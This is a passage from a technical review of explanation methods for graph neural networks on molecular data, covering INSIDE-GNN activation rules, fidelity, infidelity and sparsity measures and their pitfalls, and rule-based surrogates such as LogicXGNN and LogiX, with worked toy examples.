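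The neurons most important for the predictions typically scored only about 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider this good enough for an explanation, but in the example above, a score of 0.51 meant that 4 of the 12 nodes that fit the label did not activate the neuron. Training for longer also made neurons harder to label. Of two MUTAG networks with the same test accuracy, the one trained for 100 passes over the data had neurons with much clearer labels than the one trained for 400.

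The middling scores may arise because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, while a single concept is spread over several neurons. This is a reason to study combinations of neurons, such as activation patterns. Newer research often finds combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few items in a learned list of "features". Each feature is a weighted combination of components, so unlike an activation pattern, it takes the sizes of the activations into account. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies this method to the node embeddings of GraphCast, a GNN-based weather model.

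The clearest comparison with single neurons comes from a model that takes molecules as text rather than as graphs. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how well the best feature and the best neuron detect each of 14 functional groups, using F1, a score that is 1 only if there are no misses and no false alarms. For nitrate groups, which occur in about 0.1% of the molecules, the best feature scored 1.000 and the best neuron 0.056. For acetylenic carbon (carbon with a triple bond), the scores were 0.933 and 0.079. These results support using combinations of components, but they do not show that sets of components with activations above zero would do as well as weighted features, or that the small GNNs in the INSIDE-GNN experiments spread concepts across components in the same way.

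*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) matches features to atoms, substructures, and atoms within a particular substructure, all written in SMARTS, a standard notation for chemical patterns. This vocabulary would also be useful for activation patterns because it distinguishes "a nitrogen in a nitro group" from "an oxygen in a nitro group", whereas a mined fragment would show the same nitro group for both.

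## Explaining a single prediction and testing the explanation

INSIDE-GNN explains why the network classified a particular compound as mutagenic by producing a mask, as GNNExplainer does. It builds the mask from an activation rule and the nodes of the compound that activate that rule.

### From a rule to a mask

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tried four ways of turning these nodes into a mask:

- The node mask contains the activating nodes and the edges attached to them.
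- The ego mask contains the ego-graphs of the activating nodes, with a radius equal to the layer number.
- The decay mask gives every edge a weight that shrinks with its distance from the activating nodes.
- The top-$k$ mask contains only the five or ten edges with the highest decay weights.

For the decay weights, let $V_A$ be the set of activating nodes, $\ell$ the layer and $d(v,a)$ the number of edges between nodes $v$ and $a$. Each node gets the weight

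$$w_v = \sum_{a \in V_A,\; d(v,a)\le \ell} \frac{1}{2^{1+d(v,a)}},$$

and the weight of an edge is the sum of the weights at its two ends.

In a chain of four atoms, carbon–carbon–nitrogen–oxygen, the first component of the one-layer toy network from the start of the report is positive at the nitrogen and the oxygen. Each of these two atoms gets 1/2 for itself and 1/4 for the other, which is one edge away, for a total of 0.75. The second carbon gets 0.25 because it is next to the nitrogen, and the first carbon gets 0. The three edges, from left to right, have weights of 0.25, 1 and 1.5, so a mask with a single edge would contain the nitrogen–oxygen bond.

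Kamal and colleagues use a slightly different mask, which contains the activating nodes, their neighbours and all the edges between them.

### Fidelity, infidelity and sparsity

Real molecules rarely come with a correct explanation to compare a mask with, so researchers test masks on the network itself. Fidelity is the change in the prediction after removing the mask, and infidelity is the change after removing everything else. A good explanation has high fidelity and low infidelity. Let $g_i$ be a graph, $m_i$ its mask, $g_i \setminus m_i$ the rest of the graph, $y_i$ the class that the network predicts for $g_i$, and $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ the probability that the network gives to that class. Over $N$ graphs,

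$$\mathrm{Fid} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(g_i)_{y_i} - f(g_i\setminus m_i)_{y_i}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Infid} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(g_i)_{y_i} - f(m_i)_{y_i}\big).$$

Both measures also have an accuracy version, which ignores the probabilities and gives the share of graphs whose predicted class flips. The third measure, sparsity, is the share of the graph outside the mask:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|g_i|}\Big).$$

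In the four-atom chain, let the mask be the nitrogen, the oxygen and the bond between them. The toy network sums its embeddings to get two pooled values, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Suppose its classifier gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(2p_1-p_2)})$.

| Input | Pooled values | Probability of the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | (1.32, 1.65) | 0.73 |
| Without the mask (two carbons) | (0, 2) | 0.12 |
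| Only the mask (nitrogen–oxygen) | (2, 0) | 0.98 |

The fidelity is 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61, and the prediction flips, so the accuracy version is 1. The infidelity is 0.73 − 0.98 = −0.25, which is negative because the network's confidence is higher for the mask than for the whole chain.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count nodes, edges and node attributes in the size of a graph. The chain then has size 11 (four atoms, three bonds and four labels) and the mask has size 5, so the sparsity is 0.55. Counting only atoms would give 0.50 and counting only bonds would give 0.67, so sparsity values are comparable only if researchers count the same things.

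Under these formulas, the fidelity of a mask is the infidelity of the rest of the graph. A method can therefore raise its fidelity by putting more of the graph into the mask, so fidelity and infidelity are interpretable only alongside sparsity.

Papers name these measures differently. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) uses Fid₊ for fidelity and Fid₋ for infidelity. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) prints the two formulas the other way round, although its text still describes Fid₊ as the effect of removing the important parts. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), "FID" is a form of infidelity, so lower is better.

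### The 2022 comparison

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared INSIDE-GNN with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer (which fits a probabilistic model to the network's behaviour around one graph) and a gradient-based method. Each table cell lists fidelity, infidelity and sparsity, in that order, using the probability versions.

| Mask | AIDS | BBBP | Mutagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE-GNN, node | 0.175 / 0.767 / 0.897 | 0.362 / 0.374 / 0.870 | 0.582 / 0.237 / 0.731 |
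| INSIDE-GNN, top 5 | 0.160 / 0.770 / 0.955 | 0.271 / 0.441 / 0.969 | 0.450 / 0.341 / 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.036 / 0.036 / 0.501 | 0.100 / 0.099 / 0.501 | 0.177 / 0.140 / 0.505 |
| PGExplainer | 0.032 / 0.038 / 0.547 | 0.098 / 0.098 / 0.534 | 0.157 / 0.157 / 0.515 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.089 / 0.765 / 0.855 | 0.212 / 0.392 / 0.884 | 0.260 / 0.354 / 0.956 |

INSIDE-GNN had the highest fidelity on all six datasets. It also led when every method could keep only five edges, so larger masks do not explain its lead. On Mutagen, for example, INSIDE-GNN scored 0.450 with five edges and GNNExplainer scored 0.226. With ten edges, the only exception was on BA-2Motifs in the accuracy version of fidelity, where PGExplainer flipped 51.7% of the predictions and INSIDE-GNN flipped 49.6%.

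The paper reports an average gain of 231% over the best rival. But averaged over the six datasets, INSIDE-GNN's best score is about 2.2 times the best rival score, so the 231% looks like a ratio, and the actual increase would be a little over 100%.

GNNExplainer had lower infidelity on every dataset except BA-2Motifs. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute this to their use of a single rule to build each mask, which may identify something necessary for the network's prediction but not enough to reproduce it. They suggest combining rules.

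GNNExplainer's infidelity may be low because its mask gives most edges a weight near one half. Its sparsity of 0.50 means that the weights average about one half. On AIDS, BBBP, DD and Proteins, its fidelity and infidelity are almost equal, as one would expect if most weights were close to that average, because the mask and the rest of the graph would then be almost the same graph. Such a mask would hardly change the prediction, but it would not single out any part of the molecule either. When Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues kept only GNNExplainer's five strongest edges, its infidelity on Mutagen rose from 0.140 to 0.297, not far below INSIDE-GNN's 0.341.

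DISCERN generates small graphs for the rules, and in the shorter paper on DISCERN, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also used these graphs as masks. On the AIDS dataset, this lowered infidelity from 0.767 to between 0.031 and 0.079, but fidelity also fell, from 0.175 to about 0.026.

INSIDE-GNN takes 8 to 84 milliseconds to explain a prediction, compared with 80 to 240 for GNNExplainer and about five seconds for PGM-Explainer. These times exclude mining the rules, which took up to 59 hours.

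### Masks that cover almost the whole graph

The BA-2Motifs results show why sparsity matters:

| INSIDE-GNN mask on BA-2Motifs | Fidelity (share of flips) | Infidelity (share of flips) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 0.494 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Top 5 edges | 0.917 | 0.494 | 0.905 |

The node mask has a sparsity of 0.002, meaning that it covers 99.8% of the graph. Keeping only the mask therefore changes almost nothing, which is why its infidelity appears perfect. Removing the mask leaves almost none of the graph, and the network then predicts "ring" every time. The prediction changes for all the graphs it had classified as houses and no others, so the fidelity of 0.494 is the share of graphs classified as houses. Marking the whole graph would give these scores without using activation rules.

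The five-edge mask is the informative one, since it leaves out about 90% of the graph and still flips 92% of the predictions. However, many of these flips seem narrow. The five-edge mask flips almost twice as many predictions as the node mask, but its score on the probability version of fidelity is only slightly higher (0.353 versus 0.342).

Combining fidelity and infidelity into one number does not solve the problem. The characterization score, which *Quantifying Explanation Quality* also lists, is the harmonic mean of fidelity and one minus infidelity. With equal weights, the node mask, which covers everything, scores 0.66, slightly higher than the five-edge mask's 0.65. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) leaves sparsity out of its evaluation framework on the grounds that it rewards short explanations over faithful ones. That is a reasonable objection to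 ranking methods by sparsity, but the node mask would look excellent if sparsity were not reported.

Kamal and colleagues' results on AIDS need the same caution. Rules from beam search reached a fidelity of 0.792 and an infidelity of 0.074, while rules from exhaustive search had 0.179 and 0.767. But the beam-search masks, with a sparsity of 0.270, covered 73% of each molecule on average, while the exhaustive-search masks covered 12%. Removing three quarters of a molecule will often change the prediction, and keeping that much will often preserve it. Kamal and colleagues conclude that these rules cover too many nodes. On Mutagen, where the masks from both searches covered about 5% of the molecule, the fidelities were similar, at 0.514 and 0.499.

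A simple safeguard is to compare methods at the same mask size, as Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues did with their top-$k$ masks. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) extends this by comparing fidelity at several fixed sparsity levels, on datasets including Mutagenicity, Proteins and DD.

### Choosing the best mask for each graph

INSIDE-GNN produces up to 60 rules for a network, and a molecule can activate many of them. For each graph, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues selected the rule whose mask gave the highest fidelity and reported the fidelity of those masks. This favours INSIDE-GNN in the comparison, since they made no similar selection for the rival methods.

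Trying many masks and keeping the best could have a large effect, even if the masks are random. Suppose that removing a few random edges flips a prediction 5% of the time. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 30 random masks would flip it 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). Real masks overlap, so the true effect would be smaller, but part of INSIDE-GNN's lead may come from the number of attempts rather than the quality of the rules.

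Trying many masks and keeping the one with the highest fidelity is a legitimate way to find an explanation, but that mask's fidelity is then no longer an independent test of the rules. A fair control would be to generate the same number of random masks of the same sizes for each graph and select the best of them by fidelity too. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues did not include this control.

GNNExplainer has the opposite advantage, because its search objective is close to minimizing infidelity. Each method therefore does best on the measure that is optimized, either by the method itself or by the selection of its masks.

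### Predictions that depend on something missing

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also argue that fidelity can give a good explanation a low score. The measure relies on the prediction changing when the key part of a graph is removed, but some changes of class require adding something. A ring of five nodes cannot become a house without an extra edge, and removing atoms from a harmless molecule will rarely make it toxic. If the network classifies a compound as non-mutagenic because it has no nitro group, removing part of the compound will not reverse the prediction. They propose looking for measures that take absent features into account or that add subgraphs instead of removing them.

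The argument is sound in principle, but their own counts do not fit it well. They report separately how often each class flipped after they removed INSIDE-GNN's masks:

| Dataset and mask | Class 0 to class 1 | Class 1 to class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, node (0 = ring, 1 = house) | 0% | 100% |
| BA-2Motifs, top 5 edges | 84% | 100% |
| Mutagen, node (0 = mutagenic) | 80% | 89% |
| BBBP, node | 98% | 18% |
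| DD, node | 34% | 100% |

On Mutagen, removing atoms made the network classify 89% of the "non-mutagenic" molecules as mutagenic, while 80% flipped the other way. With GNNExplainer's masks the gap was wider, with 43% flipping to mutagenic and 10% flipping to non-mutagenic. On BA-2Motifs, removing five edges made the network classify 84% of the rings as "houses", although deleting edges can't create the triangle that distinguishes a house.

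The network's predictions for damaged graphs may be arbitrary, so the chemist should not conclude from this that the missing atoms had kept the molecules harmless.

### Graphs unlike anything in the training data

A neural network is only reliable on inputs that resemble its training data. Removing part of a molecule usually leaves a structure unlike that data, such as a chain with a gap or an isolated group. Zheng and colleagues make this objection to both fidelity and infidelity. In the mutagenicity data, they treat NO₂ as the part that makes a molecule mutagenic. NO₂ has only two edges, so a perfect explanation is much smaller than any molecule the network was trained on. If the network is given NO₂ alone, it could misclassify it even if NO₂ was the reason for the original prediction.

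*GInX-Eval* (2023) provides direct evidence of such a shift. In the network's embedding space, the explanations extracted from toxic molecules were closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones. The faithfulness rankings of explanation methods also changed from dataset to dataset, and the shift made it impossible to tell whether these changes came from the graphs themselves.

INSIDE-GNN's results contain a clear sign of the same problem. On AIDS, the accuracy version of infidelity is exactly 0.806 for all of INSIDE-GNN's masks, the gradient method, PGM-Explainer and PGExplainer's five-edge mask. The flip rates in the two directions imply that the network puts about 81% of the graphs in class 1. Infidelity would therefore take this value if the network assigned every small fragment to class 0, because all the class 1 graphs would flip and no others would. Values also repeat on DD (0.340)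 and Proteins (0.355), and they again match the share of graphs in class 1. For these masks, infidelity seems to measure how the network classifies small fragments in general, and it cannot show which mask is better.

This also helps explain the beam-search result on AIDS. Removing 73% of a molecule leaves a small fragment, and if the network assigns small fragments to class 0, most predictions will flip regardless of which atoms remain.

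### Corrected measures

GInX-Eval deals with the shift by removing the important edges from the graphs and retraining the network on what is left, so that the altered graphs match its training data. If accuracy falls, the removed edges contained information needed for the prediction. The drawback is that this tests a different network. If the original relied on nitro groups, a network retrained without them may learn to use amines and do just as well, which would wrongly suggest that nitro groups did not matter to the original.

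Zheng and colleagues keep the original network and make smaller changes to the graph. Their version of fidelity removes only a random part of the mask, and their version of infidelity keeps the whole mask plus a random part of the remaining graph. Both are averaged over many random draws. Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds, two of them in the mask. Ordinary infidelity runs the network on those two bonds alone. If the corrected measure keeps 90% of the others, the network runs on about 27 bonds, which is far closer to a normal molecule. They report that the corrected scores agree better with known correct explanations on synthetic and real data.

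Small changes may not reveal redundant causes, though. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, removing part of one will have no effect. F-Fidelity, a later method from some of the same researchers, combines random removal with fine-tuning (a short extra round of training).

Other researchers change how they build the explanation. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes several such methods. MixupExplainer augments the graphs to reduce the shift, ProxyExplainer builds substitute graphs that resemble the training data, and D4Explainer uses a generative model. An explanation built this way may include parts that were never in the chemist's compound, so she would need to know which ones the method added.

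*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations* relies mainly on agreement with human annotations, because fidelity measures can introduce a shift and favour redundant explanations. However, agreement with annotations doesn't measure whether an explanation correctly describes what the network uses. If a network detected only the triangle in the houses of BA-2Motifs, an explanation that marked just the triangle would be correct for that network but would lose points for missing the rest of the house.

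### What it means to remove an edge

Even without a shift, "removing an edge" can mean either deleting it from the graph, after which the network recomputes everything that depends on it, or keeping it and setting the messages that pass along it to zero. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) draw this distinction in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*. The two methods can give different results in a graph convolutional network, because deleting an edge lowers the degrees of the two nodes it connects and so increases the weight of their remaining neighbours, while zeroing the messages leaves these weights unchanged.

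The four-atom chain shows how much this can matter. Removing only the nitrogen–oxygen bond and keeping both atoms gives the following results.

| Operation | Probability of the positive class | Fidelity | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | – | – |
| Delete the bond | 0.53 | 0.20 | no |
| Block its messages | 0.27 | 0.46 | yes |

The same one-edge mask fails the accuracy version of fidelity under the first operation and passes it under the second.

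Di Mauro and colleagues compared deleting edges with blocking messages on nine datasets, including BA-2Motifs and Mutagenicity. They ranked edges by integrated gradients, a method that adds up the effect on the output as each edge goes gradually from absent to present. They built one ranking with each operation, then scored both rankings under both operations. The networks were graph convolutional networks, attention networks (which learn how much weight to give each neighbour) and graph isomorphism networks (which add up messages without dividing). For graph isomorphism networks, the two operations are mathematically equivalent, and the scores agreed to within rounding error. For the other two types, the choice of operation affected how the two rankings compared in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine of the 11, each ranking scored higher under the operation used to build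 it.

INSIDE-GNN's experiments used graph convolutional networks, so the choice of operation could affect their results too, but Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues do not state which one they used.

It is also unclear whether an edge counts once or twice. A network handles an undirected edge as two one-way links, and an explanation method can rank and remove each separately. In Di Mauro and colleagues' one exception, a graph convolutional network on BA-2Motifs, the effect appeared once they treated the two directions as a single unit. INSIDE-GNN's five-edge mask on the same dataset may contain one-way links, because its sparsity of 0.905 is close to that of five links out of about 51, while five undirected edges out of 25 would give 0.80. If so, removing the mask could leave edges that work in only one direction, which the network never encountered in training.

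### Recent benchmarks

Comparing an explanation with random removal separates the effect of a good explanation from the damage done by removing any edges. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use this comparison in a measure called pertinence. They remove edges one at a time, starting with the explanation's highest-ranked, until the prediction changes or they reach 100 edges. They then remove the same number in random order and record the share of steps at which the explanation's order lowered the output more. A score near 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. Ties count against the explanation, so a score slightly below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the ranking is worse than chance.

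The experiments tested eight explanation methods on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. The table gives the average pertinence of the edge rankings for three of the methods.

| Method | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
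| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. It is one of the simplest methods and takes less than 0.03 seconds. GNNExplainer ranked edges hardly better than random, but it ranked node features well for node classification (0.90). No method was best on every task and measure.

The benchmark has no graph classification tasks, so these scores may not carry over to molecules. PGExplainer did not meet the benchmark's selection criteria. Di Mauro and colleagues found a related weakness in GNNExplainer on graph classification. Repeated runs on the same graph often produced rankings that correlated only weakly, and even 1,600 rounds of optimization did not reliably stabilize them.

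Neither study tested masks built from activation rules. If GNNExplainer's edge rankings are also close to random on molecules, INSIDE-GNN's large lead over it in 2022 is weak evidence for activation rules, and a simple gradient method with the same number of edges would be a stronger baseline. The 2022 comparison included a gradient-based method that partly serves as this baseline. With five edges on Mutagen, it reached a fidelity of 0.222, about the same as GNNExplainer's 0.226 and about half of INSIDE-GNN's 0.450, but it too had only one mask per graph.

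## Combining patterns into rules that reproduce the model's predictions

INSIDE-GNN builds each mask from a single activation rule, but on the harder datasets no single rule separates the two classes. A pattern may occur in most of the molecules that the network classifies as mutagenic but also in many others, or it may reflect only one of several ways the network reaches the same prediction. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore also tested whether the network's output can be predicted from all the rules together.

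### Decision trees over pattern counts

Each graph becomes a row of pattern counts, with one number for every rule that INSIDE-GNN found, so a Mutagen molecule has 60 numbers and a BA-2Motifs graph has 20. A decision tree is then trained on these rows to predict the class that the network gives each graph. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the counts, and every path through the tests ends in a class.

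Six invented molecules show why counts can work where presence fails:

| Molecule | Nodes activating A | Nodes activating B | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | mutagenic |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | mutagenic |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | non-mutagenic |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | non-mutagenic |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | non-mutagenic |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | non-mutagenic |

Pattern A is present in all six molecules, so testing for its presence cannot separate the classes. Pattern B is absent from four molecules, two from each class. A tree that can only test for presence therefore classifies at most four of the six correctly.

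With counts, training first looks for the test that leaves the purest groups. A common measure of purity is Gini impurity, the probability that two random draws from a group have different classes. It is 0.44 for all six molecules together. Splitting them by whether B is present lowers the average to 0.33, and splitting by whether at least three nodes activate A lowers it to 0.22, so the tree tests A first. Molecules 4, 5 and 6 fail this test, and all three are non-mutagenic. Among the other three, the presence of B separates molecule 3 from molecules 1 and 2. The tree now classifies all six correctly, and its path to "mutagenic" is the rule that at least three nodes activate A and none activates B. A single activation rule could not express either the threshold on A or the absence of B.

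### Mimicry accuracy and the constant guess

Mimicry accuracy is the share of unseen graphs on which the tree predicts the same class as the network. It needs a baseline, because always guessing the network's more common prediction already scores about 0.8 on AIDS. In the table below, this baseline comes from the flip rates Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report for their masks, which imply how often the network predicts each class. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the tree eliminates.

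| Dataset | Activation rules | Mimicry accuracy | Constant guess | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 20 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 96% |
| AIDS | 60 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 79% |
| BBBP | 60 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 42% |
| Mutagen | 60 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Proteins | 29 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 63% |
| DD | 47 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 59% |

The BBBP tree has the third-highest mimicry accuracy but the smallest improvement over guessing. The Mutagen tree is slightly less accurate but reproduces much more of its network's behavior.

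Pattern counts partly reflect a molecule's size and elements, so part of the agreement with the model's predictions may come from information available without looking inside the network. A tree that uses only the number of atoms of each element would be a stronger baseline, but Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report no such comparison.

Some of the graphs used to test the tree had also been used to find the patterns. The best "house" pattern on BA-2Motifs has 474 supporting graphs, and the network classifies only about 494 graphs as houses. The pattern search must therefore have used nearly the whole dataset, probably including most of the test graphs.

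Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is not yet an interpretable model, because its tests refer to sets of hidden components. They do not report how deep the trees are either, and a deep tree over 60 counts would be hard to read even if every pattern had a clear meaning. (They also conclude that the rules capture the network's inner workings, which is a stronger claim than agreement on outputs can support.)

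### Shorter trees, and what they are fitted to

ActiMine-GNN, which Raj and Mileo published in February 2026, mines frequent patterns with FP-growth, keeps the top 100 per layer and fits a decision tree. Each path through the tree has at most four tests and ends with at least three graphs. A tree of this depth has at most 16 paths, and Raj and Mileo obtained between 8 and 15 rules per layer. They found that deeper trees gave much longer rules for a marginal gain. One of their rules for BA-2Motifs classifies a graph as a five-node ring if at least one node activates pattern 13 and at least one activates pattern 27.

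Raj and Mileo fit their trees to $y_i$, the class they also use to rank patterns, so it is again unclear whether the target is the true class or the network's prediction. They write the predicted class as $c^\star$, which suggests that $y_i$ is the true class. However, the activation matrices in their diagram of the method have a column headed "Output", which would fit predictions better.

A tree fitted to the true classes explains the data rather than the network. Suppose a hidden layer contains information about nitro groups that the final classifier ignores. The tree would still include a rule about nitro groups, because they help predict mutagenicity, and a chemist reading it would wrongly conclude that the network relies on them.

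Raj and Mileo don't report mimicry accuracy, which would show how closely the trees' predictions match the network's. They mention "high alignment" between the network and XGBoost models trained on the same features, but they give no number and list measuring this agreement as future work. XGBoost combines many trees, so even high agreement would not show that the short, readable trees match the network's predictions.

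They report results for masks made from the rules instead. These are the figures for the second layer:

| Dataset | Rules | "Fidelity" | "Infidelity" | "Sparsity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 12 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| AIDS | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| BBBP | 13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

"Fidelity", "infidelity" and "sparsity" all differ here from their usual meanings. Fidelity is the share of graphs that keep their predicted class when only the nodes in the mask remain. Infidelity is 1 minus fidelity, so it adds no information. Raj and Mileo cite it as evidence that the nodes in the mask are necessary, but showing this requires removing those nodes and observing the prediction. Sparsity is the share of nodes in the mask, so lower values mean smaller masks.

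In one example, they do delete a single node from a five-node ring, which breaks the ring. They state that this flips the prediction in 94% of the graphs to which the rule applies. But they also report 0.94 for keeping the mask, so it is unclear which of the two they measured.

Raj and Mileo's AIDS result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. The training, validation and test accuracies of their three networks match INSIDE-GNN's to the last printed digit, so the networks may well be the same. Keeping only INSIDE-GNN's node masks preserved the prediction for 19% of the AIDS graphs, whereas Raj and Mileo report 91% while keeping a similar share of the molecule. They count only graphs to which a rule applies and choose the best of several mask types for each graph, but these choices probably do not explain such a large difference.

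Their claim to have the smallest masks probably rests on a mix-up about what sparsity means. Nearly all of their sparsity values for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer match those in the 2022 INSIDE-GNN table, truncated to two decimals. In that table, sparsity is the share of the graph *outside* the mask. PGM-Explainer's 0.85 on AIDS would then mean that its mask covers 15% of the molecule, the same as ActiMine-GNN's, and PGExplainer's 0.95 on BA-2Motifs would mean that its mask covers only 5% of the graph.

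### Rules stated in terms of the graph

A rule such as "at least one node activates pattern 13" still leaves the chemist to find out what pattern 13 is. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, build rules whose parts can be translated into conditions on atoms and bonds. Their method has four steps:

1. It fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the pooled embedding of the last layer, and keeps the components and thresholds that the tree uses.
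2. It compares these components with their thresholds at every node, which gives each node a string of zeros and ones. It also gives each node a code for the shape of its ego-graph, ignoring the elements. A shape and a string together form a predicate, and a graph satisfies the predicate if at least one of its nodes has exactly that combination.
3. It fits a second tree to the presence or absence of each predicate and reads the rules from its paths.
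4. For nodes whose ego-graphs have the same shape, it fits a further tree that predicts the string from the elements and their positions in the ego-graph. The resulting grounding rules replace conditions on hidden components with conditions on the input.

In Geng and colleagues' toy example, a one-layer network needs only one component, with a threshold of 0.18, and the method finds six predicates. Two have the same shape but different strings, and the grounding step identifies the central node as type A in one and type B in the other. The final rule assigns a graph to class 1 if it has a node with exactly two neighbours.

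These predicates are stricter than activation patterns, because the zeros must match as well as the ones. They also record only whether a match is present, so a rule cannot require three occurrences.

Geng and colleagues test the translated rules rather than the hidden ones. Their measure, data-grounded fidelity, is the share of test graphs for which the rules give the network's prediction, weighted to offset unequal class sizes. A graph that satisfies the rules of both classes or of neither counts as an error. They compare their method with GLGExplainer, which combines PGExplainer's masks into logical formulas, and GraphTrail, which builds formulas from the trees of messages that reach each node.

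| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GraphTrail | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (synthetic) | 82.7% | 79.8% | 31.1% |
| BBBP | 85.3% | 50.0% | no rules |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4% | 65.9% | 39.0% |
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 73.8% | 60.0% | 9.6% |
| IMDB (film genre) | 74.2% | 35.4% | 0.0% |

If the weights give both classes equal influence, a constant guess scores 50%. GraphTrail scored exactly this on BBBP, where all its explanatory subgraphs were chemically invalid and matched nothing. LogicXGNN took about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity, compared with 12 minutes for GLGExplainer and more than five hours for GraphTrail. It also finished on three large collections of social networks, where the other two methods exceeded the 12-hour limit. It scored 87.4% on Reddit threads, 65.0% on GitHub and 59.7% on Twitch, the last not far above a constant guess.

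In BAMultiShapes, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two different shapes out of a house, a wheel and a grid. With trees of depth 5, the rules included clauses for two of the combinations, house with wheel and wheel with grid. With depth 10, they covered all three. This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule with several alternatives, which a single pattern or a single generated graph could not express.

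The scores may be somewhat too high, because Geng and colleagues report the best result over several tree depths and split the data only into training and test sets. The rules also contain little about the network's mistakes, because they build the table of predicates only from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. The second tree is therefore never trained on a graph for which explaining the network would differ from explaining the data. Testing on all graphs reveals some of the resulting errors, but adding the misclassified training graphs to the table would be a simple improvement.

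The predicates can also make distinctions that the network cannot, although Geng and colleagues state that their shape codes are exactly as expressive as a standard GNN. For example, suppose one molecule is a ring of three carbons and another is a ring of six, with two hydrogens bonded to each carbon. A graph convolutional network that receives only the elements computes the same embedding for every carbon in both rings, because each has the same kinds of neighbours at every step. With mean pooling, it gives the two molecules identical outputs. The carbons' ego-graphs have different shapes, however, because a carbon's two carbon neighbours are bonded to each other only in the smaller ring. If ring size correlated with the predictions, the rules could include it even though the network cannot detect it.

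### Reading rules from the final classifier

LogiX, which Ragno and colleagues introduced in 2025, approximates only the last part of the network, the classifier that turns the pooled embedding into a prediction. It trains a logic layer to give the same outputs as this classifier. The layer first converts each pooled component into a condition with a learned threshold, such as "component 1 is above 2". It then adds up the weights of the conditions that hold and predicts the class if the total plus a bias is above zero. The layer is easy to convert into rules because no weight can be negative.

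Ragno, in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, gives an example of a layer with three conditions, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, whose weights are 5, 2 and 2, and a bias of −2.5. To outweigh the bias, the weights of the conditions that hold must add up to more than 2.5. Condition $x_1$ is enough alone, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ are enough only together, when their weights add up to 4. The layer is therefore equivalent to the rule "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$".

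Each condition in a LogiX rule requires a component to be above a threshold, and no weight can count against a class, so a rule can never require a component to be low. A network that classifies a molecule as non-mutagenic because some component is near zero would therefore be difficult to describe with such rules.

Ragno and colleagues tested LogiX on graph isomorphism networks with five layers. Averaged over five runs, the logic layer gave the same class as the original network on 100% of the BA-2Motifs graphs, 96% for PROTEINS, 93% for MUTAG, 90% for Mutagenicity, 89% for BBBP and 88% for NCI1. The standard deviation for BBBP was 12 percentage points, so agreement must have fallen below 80% in at least one run. The averages for BBBP and Mutagenicity are close to those of INSIDE-GNN's trees, but the networks differ, so this is weak evidence about which method is better.

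To explain a single prediction, LogiX divides the credit for each component in the rule among the nodes, according to how much each node contributed to the pooled value. Ragno's slides show a graph of three nodes and the rule "the sum of $h_1$ is above 2 and the maximum of $h_2$ is above 0.5". $h_1$ is 1 at all three nodes, so each gets a third of the credit for it. Only the second node has a positive $h_2$, so it gets all the credit for $h_2$. Averaging the two gives the second node about two thirds of the credit and each of the others about a sixth.

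Ragno and colleagues then removed the nodes with the most credit and measured how much the prediction changed. LogiX had the highest fidelity on BA-2Motifs, MUTAG and NCI1. On Mutagenicity and BBBP, LogiX did better with small masks, but GStarX, which treats nodes as players in a cooperative game, did better with large ones. A chemist would usually prefer small masks, so LogiX's advantage there is more useful. The comparison did not include INSIDE-GNN, although Plantevit and Robardet worked on both it and LogiX.

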